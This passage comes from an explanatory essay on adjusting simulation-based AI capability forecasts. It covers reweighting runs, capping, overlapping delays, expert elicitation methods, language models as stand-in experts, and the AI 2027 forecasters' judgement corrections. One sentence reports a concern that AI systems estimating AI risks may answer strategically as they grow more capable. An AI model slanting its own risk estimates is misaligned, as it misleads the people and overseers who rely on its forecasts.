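Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, worked out a general way to do this for economic forecasts, for example to make a statistical model agree with what financial markets expect of interest rates. Let $\pi_i$ be the original probability of run $i$ and $\pi_i^*$ the new one. Many sets of new probabilities would satisfy the forecaster's condition. The method picks the one with the smallest relative entropy, a measure of departure from the original probabilities that is zero when nothing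 changes:

$$\min_{\pi^*} \sum_i \pi_i^* \log\frac{\pi_i^*}{\pi_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i^*\, g(T_i) = \bar g, \quad \sum_i \pi_i^* = 1$$

The function $g$ picks out the quantity the forecaster has a view about, and $\bar g$ is the value it should have on average. The solution multiplies each probability by an exponential factor, which is why economists call it tilting:

$$\pi_i^* = \frac{\pi_i\,e^{\gamma g(T_i)}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,e^{\gamma g(T_j)}}$$

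The number $\gamma$ takes whatever value makes the condition hold. For a view about a single probability, $g$ is 1 for runs that arrive by the chosen date and 0 for the others, so every early run gets the same factor. If the model's probability is $p$ and the forecaster's is $q$, the formula reduces to

$$\pi_i^* = \pi_i\,\frac{q}{p} \ \text{ for early runs}, \qquad \pi_i^* = \pi_i\,\frac{1-q}{1-p} \ \text{ for the others}$$

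In the example, each of the four early runs drops from 10% to 5%, and each of the other six rises to 13.3%. Tallman and West prove in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (2022) that the same scaling is exact for any number of intervals, so a forecaster can impose several percentiles at once. *Incorporating Views on Marginal Distributions in the Calibration of Risk Models* (2014) extends the method to an expert's entire distribution for a quantity.

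Views about averages carry two risks that views about percentiles avoid. The first is that they can shift a lot of weight to the most distant date, because weight there raises the average most. The mean waiting time in the ten runs is 9.5 years, and if the forecaster tilts the runs to a mean of 12, the weight on the run that arrives in 2057 rises from 10% to about 18%. The second is that the mean doesn't exist if some runs never reach the milestone.

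A forecaster who is not fully confident in the new probability can apply part of the correction. *Fully Flexible Views* (Meucci, 2010), which adapted the method for investment portfolios, mixes the old and new probabilities as $(1-c)\,\pi_i + c\,\pi_i^*$, where $c$ is the confidence in the view. With $c = 0.5$, the chance of arrival by 2032 would be 30%.

Reweighting cannot create a future that the model never simulated. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival after 2060, no set of weights on these ten runs will produce it, and Robertson and colleagues note that the minimisation then has no solution. A milder version of the problem arises when only a few runs fit the view. The effective sample size measures this:

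$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i (\pi_i^*)^2}$$

Ten equal weights give an effective sample size of 10, and the reweighted example gives 8.6. In one of Tallman and West's examples, raising the quartiles of a simulated total by 5, 15 and 20% left an effective sample of about 70% of the original, while raising them by 15, 25 and 50% left only 17%. A low figure is a sign that the forecast now rests on a few runs and that the judgement conflicts with the model, but it doesn't show whether the judgement or the model is right. Robertson and colleagues found that restrictions that severely distorted the weights improved the forecasts in some cases but not in others.

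The scaling also assumes that the forecaster's reason for doubt leaves the relative odds among the early runs unchanged. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give this as the condition for the rule to be valid. A general loss of confidence in early dates may meet it, but a data shortage that starts in 2031 doesn't, because it should count against the run that arrives in 2032 and not the one that arrives in 2029. More generally, Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, discuss incoherences that minimal-information updating can produce. Choosing the smallest change is a convention, so the forecaster still needs a reason to think the change is small.

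### Capping and flooring individual runs

Some knowledge takes the form of a limit. The forecaster may be sure that nothing can happen before a certain data centre opens, or that a process the model omits would rule out very slow outcomes. Each run can then stay as it is unless it breaks the limit:

$$T_i' = \min\big(\max(T_i, a),\, b\big)$$

With a floor $a$ of 4 years and a cap $b$ of 15, the runs for 2029 and 2030 move to 2031, and those for 2044 and 2057 move to 2042. The median doesn't change. But three of the ten runs now have the Automated Coder arriving at exactly the same moment in 2031, which is implausible. The cap is also hard to defend, since it makes the Automated Coder certain to exist by 2042.

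Limits make more sense for durations. Automated hardware research, for example, could make a takeoff of several decades implausible. To keep runs from piling up at one value, the forecaster can draw a separate limit for each run, as Halstead does for takeoff in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast. The final forecast keeps an elicited probability only if the forecaster imposes the limits before reweighting the runs. If the forecaster first reweights the runs to give a 20% chance of arrival by 2032, then imposes a floor of 2033, the 20% becomes zero.

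### What the seven operations do to the tails

The table gives the year in which each percentile falls, along with the latest date that the corrected forecast allows.

| Operation | 10th | 50th | 90th | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2029 | 2033 | 2044 | 2057 |
| Shift by two years | 2031 | 2035 | 2046 | 2059 |
| Stretch waiting times, $k = 1.5$ | 2028 | 2033 | 2055 | 2094 |
| Cut the pace by a third at once | 2030 | 2036 | 2052 | 2072 |
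| Cut the pace by a third from 2031 | 2029 | 2034 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Mix with the fallback, $w = 0.8$ | 2030 | 2034 | 2057 | 2127 |
| Average with a second model | 2029 | 2032 | 2039 | 2057 |
| Reweight to 20% by 2032 | 2030 | 2036 | 2057 | 2057 |
| Floor at 2031, cap at 2042 | 2031 | 2033 | 2042 | 2042 |

The shift keeps the model output's 15-year gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Cutting the pace from 2031 lengthens the late tail and does not change the early one. Stretching and capping give the same median but have opposite effects on the tails, so a forecaster who publishes only the corrected median leaves out most of the correction. Even three percentiles can omit an important difference. Mixing and reweighting both put the 90th percentile at 2057, but reweighting leaves no chance of a later date, while mixing leaves a 10% chance spread over the following 70 years.

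### Corrections that share a cause

Forecasters with several worries often estimate a delay for each and add them up. The total will be too large if the delays come from the same cause and overlap in time. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slump in AI investment. A slump would slow both chip purchases and hiring, and either slowdown on its own would delay the Automated Coder by two years. Because the laboratories would be short of chips and staff during the same period, the two together would delay it by three years. Estimating the delays separately gives an expected delay of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ years for each, or 1.2 years in total, but the real expected delay is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ years.

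The overlap can also be in the forecaster's definitions. Someone who allows for a government freeze on data centres under "regulation", and again under "compute shortages", has included one event twice even if the two headings sound distinct. (Some obstacles do make each other worse, and then the sum is too small.)

A shared cause has the opposite effect on the width of the forecast. If two delays have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their sum is

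$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If two delays each have a standard deviation of one year, the standard deviation of their total is 1.4 years if they are independent and 1.9 years if their correlation is 0.8. A forecaster who adds separate estimates and treats them as independent can get a correction that is too large on average and has too narrow an uncertainty range.

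It is safer to start from the cause of the delay. The forecaster estimates the chance of a slump, here 30%, and how long a delay it would cause, then applies the full delay to a random 30% of the runs and leaves the rest unchanged. Shifting every run by the average delay of 0.9 years would give the wrong delay whether or not the slump happens.

### Keeping milestones consistent

Forecasts often cover several milestones, and later ones depend on earlier ones. Suppose each of the ten runs also has a date for the end of takeoff, and takeoff is slower in runs where the Automated Coder arrives late. The table shows these dates beside two of the corrections to the Automated Coder's arrival date.

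| Automated Coder | End of takeoff | Automated Coder after a two-year shift | Probability of run after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 5% |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 5% |
| 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 5% |
| 2032 | 2034 | 2034 | 5% |
| 2033 | 2035 | 2035 | 13.3% |
| 2034 | 2036 | 2036 | 13.3% |
| 2036 | 2039 | 2038 | 13.3% |
| 2039 | 2043 | 2041 | 13.3% |
| 2044 | 2050 | 2046 | 13.3% |
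| 2057 | 2067 | 2059 | 13.3% |

If the forecaster shifts the Automated Coder by two years but forgets to shift the later milestone, takeoff has a negative duration in the first three runs and a duration of zero in the next three. Both milestones then have a median of 2035, so someone who saw only the published medians would conclude that the forecaster expects an instant takeoff, which the forecaster does not believe.

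Reweighting avoids this because a run's probability applies to everything in it. Once the early runs become less likely, so do the early ends of takeoff that belong to them. The median end of takeoff moves from 2035 to 2039 without any further judgement. Robertson and colleagues show the mechanism for two quantities with a joint normal distribution. If the forecaster moves the mean of the second from $\theta_2$ to $\mu_2$, the mean of the first moves from $\theta_1$ to

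$$\mu_1 = \theta_1 + \frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{22}}\,(\mu_2 - \theta_2)$$

Here $\Sigma_{12}$ is their covariance and $\Sigma_{22}$ is the variance of the second. In the ten runs the ratio $\Sigma_{12}/\Sigma_{22}$ is about 1.3, so each year of delay to the Automated Coder should delay the end of takeoff by about 1.3 years. The runs are far from normally distributed, but the formula still works well. Reweighting raises the mean date of the Automated Coder by 2.0 years and the mean end of takeoff by 2.65 years, where the formula gives about 2.6.

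Other operations can also keep the milestones in order if the forecaster applies them to whole runs. A shift is consistent if it moves both dates. A cap or floor is consistent if it applies to the length of takeoff and the forecaster recalculates the end of takeoff from the start date in each run. Halstead combines the two approaches by limiting the length of takeoff within each run and reweighting the runs to match his forecast for the Automated Coder.

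A consistent forecast can still be wrong, because reweighting keeps the model's link between milestones. In the ten runs, a late Automated Coder goes with a slow takeoff. But if the delay comes from late data centres, and researchers keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, takeoff might be unusually fast once the computers arrive. Reweighting would still make slow takeoffs more likely, even though the forecaster's explanation of the delay suggests a fast one. In that case the forecaster has to correct the length of takeoff too, or add the delay to the model.

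## Obtaining the judgement from experts

All these operations need numbers that no simulation can supply, such as the chance of an investment slump or the delay it would cause. A forecaster can guess them alone or ask people who know more about chips, data or the finances of AI companies. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities.

### Asking about the factor instead of the date

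An expert can be asked for the probability that a factor will operate and, separately, for its effect if it does. This is more informative than showing the expert the model's median date and asking for a better one.

For example, an expert might put the chance of a training data shortage at 30% and expect it, if it happens, to begin in 2031 and halve the pace of progress. In a random 30% of the ten runs from the last section, any wait for the Automated Coder remaining at the start of 2031 therefore doubles. The other runs don't change. The median arrival date moves from 2033 to 2034 and the 90th percentile from 2044 to 2057, while the chance of arrival by the start of 2031 remains 30%.

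Suppose the forecaster had asked only for a corrected median, and the expert had done this calculation privately and answered 2034. The forecaster might then delay every run by a year. That would put the 90th percentile at 2045, twelve years earlier than her view implies. It would also cut the chance of arrival by 2031 to 20%, although she expects no shortage before then.

Experts who disagree can also give the same corrected date. A second expert, who is certain of a data shortage from 2031 but expects it to slow progress by only a third, would give the same median of 2034. The two disagree about whether a shortage is coming, and a study of the remaining stock of data might resolve that.

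The size of the effect also needs a range. The expert can give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the cut in pace, and the simulation can draw a value for each run in which a shortage occurs. The forecaster should also ask how much of the slowdown the measured trend already includes, to avoid counting it twice.

AI forecasters have begun to ask such questions. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) predicted how fast AI would progress, conditional on hypothetical findings about its ability to do AI research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panellists considered which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040. Another reason to ask conditional questions, according to Sarma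 and colleagues, is that policymakers need to know how a forecast would change if they acted differently.

### Delphi and SHELF

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it as a process in which experts read the same briefing and each give an estimate, with written reasons, before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the panel agrees and disagrees and why the outliers differ. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers converge.

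Three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years. An AI forecast may be out of date by the time such a study ends. Convergence is also weak evidence of accuracy, because experts may move towards the panel's average without learning anything.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), designed by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, relies on discussion in a small group with a facilitator. The group first agrees on exactly which quantity it is estimating and reviews a dossier of evidence. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. For example, an expert whose median for the cut in pace from a data shortage is one half would set the lower quartile by choosing the value that splits the cases below one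 half into two equally likely parts.

The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's figures and shows them all side by side. The experts discuss the differences, then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. The facilitator fits a curve to this joint judgement and tells the experts what it implies, such as the chance that the pace falls by more than 70%, so that they can object if it looks wrong.

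SHELF produces a distribution and the reasons for it, and a forecaster can put the distribution straight into a simulation. But a confident speaker can sway the group, and the procedure doesn't test whether that person's probabilities are accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, first tests the experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. The experts also answer the target questions, which are the ones the study is about. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seeds and future changes as targets.

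For each question, an expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These mark off four ranges, and the true value should fall in them with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the two scores that follow. With $N$ seeds, of which a share $s_k$ fell in range $k$, the calibration score is

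$$C = \Pr\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \log\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

The sum is the relative entropy also used in reweighting the runs, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentiles were correct would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the expert's poor result.

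An expert could score well on calibration with correct but very wide ranges. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones:

$$\bar I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the fraction of the scale for seed $i$ that the expert's range $k$ takes up. The scale is the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's percentiles, extended by 10% at each end. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times \bar I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off.

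Suppose there are 20 seeds, all on a scale from 0 to 100. For every seed, Expert A answers 20, 50 and 80, and Expert B answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four ranges | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 90% | 10% |

Well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss about two of the 20 true values. A's intervals miss five and B's miss eight. B is five times as informative but gets a ninth of A's weight, because calibration scores vary over orders of magnitude, unlike information scores. The final distribution for each target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst scores the same kind of average on the seed questions, as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the highest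 product of calibration and information scores.

Good performance on the seeds may not carry over to the targets. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises a doubt about early comparisons of performance weights with equal weights, because they measured success by the method's own product of scores and used the same seeds that had determined the weights. Practitioners have since calculated weights from some seeds and tested them on others. Performance weights still did better than equal weights in these tests, though less well than on the seeds that produced them.

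### Why good seed questions about AI are scarce

An analyst studying food prices can write seed questions about as many past price changes as the experts have time for. More seed questions let the analyst measure the experts better, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that they also take longer to answer.

An analyst testing experts' judgement about a data shortage in AI has few similar past events to ask about. No shortage has yet halted progress, so no expert has a record of predicting the effects of one. The analyst could ask about benchmark scores instead, but someone who predicts next quarter's scores well may know little about how laboratories would cope without new text. Specialists also tend to know the published scores already, and employees of AI companies may know the unpublished ones. Experts won't already know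 results due in a few months, but asking about those tests only short-range forecasts.

The outcomes of AI seeds also tend to be correlated. If a new training method raises scores on a dozen benchmarks, an expert who didn't foresee it gets a dozen questions wrong for one reason. Cooke's calibration score treats these as a dozen independent errors. Calleo simulated experts with correct percentiles and seeds that share a cause, and found that a test at the 5% level rejected up to 68% of these experts.

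Adding more seeds of the same sort helps only up to a point. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least $\rho$, Calleo's model limits the number of independent seeds they are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} < \frac{3.68}{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, any number of seeds is equivalent to fewer than 15 independent ones. If AI benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for what experts already know, the limit would be about seven, too few to reliably tell a good expert from a mediocre one. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they require an estimate of the correlation, which is uncertain.

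### Elicited inputs in Epoch's Direct Approach model

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is an early example of elicited values changing an AI forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who exchanged arguments as well as probabilities. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

In May 2023 Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model. It uses scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to its training compute, to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. It then projects when growing budgets and better algorithms will meet that requirement. Rose Hadshar and the institute replaced three of Epoch's inputs with values from the tournament.

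| | Epoch's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Growth in spending (% a year) | 34–91 | 6–11 | 6–20 |
| Initial spending on the largest training run ($ million) | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | not given | 3.75% | 16% |

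The superforecasters expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch allowed for 1.6 to 4.5 times. The new inputs delayed the median by 29 years for the superforecasters and 16 years for the experts. Spending growth accounted for the largest part of the difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch's are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. (Another table in the same analysis gives Epoch's range for algorithms as 0.35 to 0.75.) The forecasters also answered a narrower question, about how efficiently systems can be trained to classify images in the ImageNet database. Some gave low figures because nobody seemed to be submitting new entries to ImageNet's public leaderboard. That is a sensible reason to expect slow progress on ImageNet, but it has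 little bearing on language models.

A later estimate, from Kwa's small 2026 model for METR, is much higher than the tournament's figures. The model starts with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is above the 0.65 at the top of Epoch's range. This figure is a model input for frontier AI research rather than a measurement of progress on ImageNet, so it can't show that the forecasters answered their own question incorrectly. It does suggest that their answers were poor inputs for a model of advanced AI.

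The last two rows of the table show that the inputs captured little of the forecasters' opinion. With the superforecasters' own values, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a follow-up survey their median probability was 3.75%. If their forecast was a weighted average of the model's and a fallback's, the model's weight was at most about 7%. The survey defined transformative AI as annual world output more than 15% above any earlier year's, so some of the gap may reflect doubt that capable AI would cause such growth. Eliciting only inputs leaves a panel's doubts about the model out of the result, so anyone who wants the panel's all-things-considered forecast has to ask for it.

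### How wording changes the answers

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, which might take a long time, though 69 years is a lot to attribute to adoption. They add that even with a fixed definition, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a forecaster can ask for the year in which the probability reaches 50% or for the probability by a given year. Lifland's correction in December 2025 was about a year and a half, so the framing effect could easily be larger than a correction based on survey answers. Forecasters can reduce this risk by asking experts for the same belief in two ways and going back to them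 when the answers conflict.

The options that a survey offers can also affect its results. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly, asked panellists which of three scenarios for 2030 would best match reality. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes. Panellists might treat that scenario as the least they should expect and raise their forecasts. The institute replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, that its panellists could understand this, and that it had not designed the question to capture extremes. Sceptics therefore had a valid option to choose, but the scenarios may still have changed panellists' expectations. The institute could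 test this by giving a random half of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario.

The same question led to a reporting error. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported their average estimate for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who is sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute corrected the wording after these criticisms, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP*.

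### Few experts, and much private information

Suitable experts can be hard to find. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) thought that people who know both a specialist field and AI development are even rarer. They thought superforecasters might partly fill the gap but doubted that general forecasting skill would be enough for highly technical questions. In the XPT, about a third of the experts who answered the questions on algorithms and spending were specialists in other fields.

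Much of the relevant evidence is also private. AI companies can best see how much AI is speeding up their own research, but Sarma and colleagues note that competition and fear of regulation may keep them from sharing what they know. An outside panel therefore lacks information that would improve its correction, while insiders have a commercial interest in what the public believes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what leaders of AI companies have warned about. Either private knowledge or commercial interest could explain the gap. Sharing the evidence probably wouldn't remove all disagreement, because people in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

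Disagreement between experts also affects how wide a correction's uncertainty range should be. In LEAP, about half of the variance in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. A forecaster who relies on one typical panellist therefore leaves out about half the variance, and the standard deviation of the whole panel's forecast would be about 1.4 times that panellist's.

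### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce and slow, several groups have tried language models instead. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi study in which 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, in 40 professional roles, forecast 100 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were settled after the model's training data ended. The copies' probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus community and better calibrated on this set. However, good calibration does not prove skill, because a forecaster who gives every event the same base rate can also be well calibrated.

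Lorenz and Fritz used panels of five personas run on stronger models. They withheld one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' results. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so the original estimates relied on information the models already had about particular agents.

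The language-model panels also came close to some human judgements. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels had differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0. But the language models diverged from people on distant extrapolations, and on one benchmark their largest error came when the withheld agent was better than any they had seen. Correcting an AI capability forecast requires estimates for systems better than any that exist, and this evidence is weakest for those systems.

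Five personas on one model are not equivalent to five experts. In the first round, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. A panel built on a single model will therefore look far more certain than it should, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models.

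Conditional questions are easy to misread. The briefing for a ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The researchers wanted the amount given that a victim pays, but four of the five panellists simulated by each language model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After the researchers stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A human expert who is asked how much a data shortage would delay progress could make the same mistake by lowering the estimate to allow for the chance that no shortage occurs.

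Language models are also badly overconfident when they state ranges. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5), but longer reasoning did not consistently help.

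The researchers could correct most of this by measuring the models' errors on 30% of the questions, as multiples of the stated interval widths, and widening the intervals on the other questions to match. For example, if 95% of errors were smaller than twice the stated width, the new interval would extend twice that width on either side of the estimate. This correction works only if the new questions resemble those with known answers, so good seed questions matter as much here as in Cooke's method.

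Evidence on language models as general forecasters is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on a standard set of questions, while *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a public tournament in which human experts won by a significant margin. Stronger models have appeared since, but better general forecasting wouldn't settle every doubt about using them to correct AI capability forecasts. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI, since their answers reflect their training data and may become strategic as the systems grow more capable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) had several language models forecast AI benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. They all expected the scores to rise but differed widely on how much,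 and a forecaster needs the size of the change to make a correction.

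## Corrections in the AI 2027 and AI Futures forecasts

Each AI 2027 forecaster chose parameters for a model, looked at the distribution it produced, and then wrote down a different distribution as his own belief. They did not use seed questions or Delphi rounds. They have published both distributions since April 2025, usually with reasons, so readers can see what happened to the corrections as the model changed.

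### Three corrections in April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a Superhuman Coder would arrive. The simpler one extends the time-horizon trend. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time AI would need to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. FutureSearch put its own estimates into the benchmarks-and-gaps model only. The table gives each forecaster's medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

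| | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland gave his reasons later, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He had allowed for the chance that the model rested on confused thinking, had a poor framework or missed important factors. He had also given some weight to other methods, which generally suggested later dates. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned geopolitics and macroeconomics as influences outside the models, but they didn't explain how Jurkovic got from 2027 to 2028. Jurkovic's final median is later than either model's,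 but his 90th percentile of 2040 lies between the models' 2033 and 2044, so his correction wasn't a simple delay.

FutureSearch's concerns differed from Lifland's stated doubts, which were mostly about the model itself. Dan Schwarz, a FutureSearch forecaster, listed the group's concerns in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027* (2025): governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, a leading laboratory might suffer a setback (OpenAI, for example, might lose a lawsuit over its for-profit arm), or the laboratories might not make coding AI their first priority. The model excludes several of these possibilities by assumption.

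FutureSearch's correction was probably larger than Lifland's, although subtracting the rounded years in the table gives one year for FutureSearch and two for Lifland. Schwarz gave FutureSearch's medians in full as January 2032 and November 2033, which are 22 months apart, although he described the correction as about one year. Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median was December 2028, so his corrected median of "2030" could be 13 to 24 months later. The AI Futures Project reads a bare year in its old forecasts as the middle of that year, which would make his correction about 18 months.

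The corrections account for little of the disagreement between FutureSearch and the AI 2027 forecasters. Their model medians were 37 months apart before the corrections, because FutureSearch used more pessimistic estimates for the gaps. At the 2024 pace of progress, it allowed 8 months more than the AI 2027 forecasters for AI to cope with large code bases, 14 more for work without ready-made feedback, 7 more to reach the required cost and speed, and 10 more for everything else. Schwarz called feedback the biggest point of disagreement. He argued that if a piece of software takes a person six months, developers can hardly produce training examples of such work, or check an AI's attempts at it, much faster than that. FutureSearch also expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the AI 2027 forecasters relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. Forecasters can express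 the same doubt through a pessimistic parameter estimate or through a correction, so the size of a correction is a poor measure of how sceptical they are.

The scenario's title caused more confusion than any of these figures. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model, for instance, peaked in 2027 but had its median at the end of 2028. In January 2026, several newspapers reporting that the group had delayed its forecast exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

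### Five years from rebuilding the model

Lifland began revising the models within weeks. By 7 May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, he had moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the benchmarks and gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, accounting for diminishing returns, added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and 8 months to the benchmarks and gaps forecast. The original models had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the productivity of software research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, but in practice each further gain is harder to find.

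The preferred model now gave almost the same date that Lifland had reached by judgement a month earlier. Part of his correction was an allowance for undiscovered mistakes, and some had just been found. Keeping the full allowance would count those mistakes twice, once in the model and again in the correction. But a large mistake is also evidence that the model has others. Lifland's later forecasts suggest that he kept much of the allowance. His median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 in April to 2033 in July. He attributed this to the model corrections and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

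The rebuilt model of December 2025 moved the date much further. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the predicted arrival of a Superhuman Coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project broke the difference down roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
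| Less acceleration of research by AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

These figures assume that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier in both models. If the old model uses plain exponential growth instead, its date is September 2028 and the difference shrinks to about three and a quarter years.

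The two years in the second row come from diminishing returns and a lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers on the way to the milestone. About half of the reduction in that estimate comes from fixing the interpolation bug, and the other half from dropping an interpolation method that was optimistic even when it worked as intended. The row for experiments covers a factor that was unmodelled in the strict sense, because the old model treated software progress as depending on labour alone and could not represent researchers waiting for computers to run their tests. Measured progress contributed little, with about 0.6 years of the first row coming from an 80% time horizon that had grown more slowly than expected. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

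Lifland's judgement-based correction had the right sign but was too small. Over the full range of his parameters, the new model's median for the Superhuman Coder was five years later than the old time-horizon model's August 2027, or around August 2032. His corrected forecast of 2030 had covered about three of those five years. The model he trusted more had a median of December 2028, and from there his forecast had covered about a year and a half of the three years and eight months to the new median.

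Lifland was still pleased with the correction, and wrote in December that 2030 now looked "more right" than the model's 2028. But no Superhuman Coder had arrived and the new model uses his parameters, so he was comparing one of his own forecasts with another. The comparison shows that his earlier judgement agreed with his later thinking. It shows little about which factors he had foreseen, because an allowance for a confused model or missing factors would have looked equally good whatever the mistakes turned out to be.

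### Opposite corrections for coding and for takeoff

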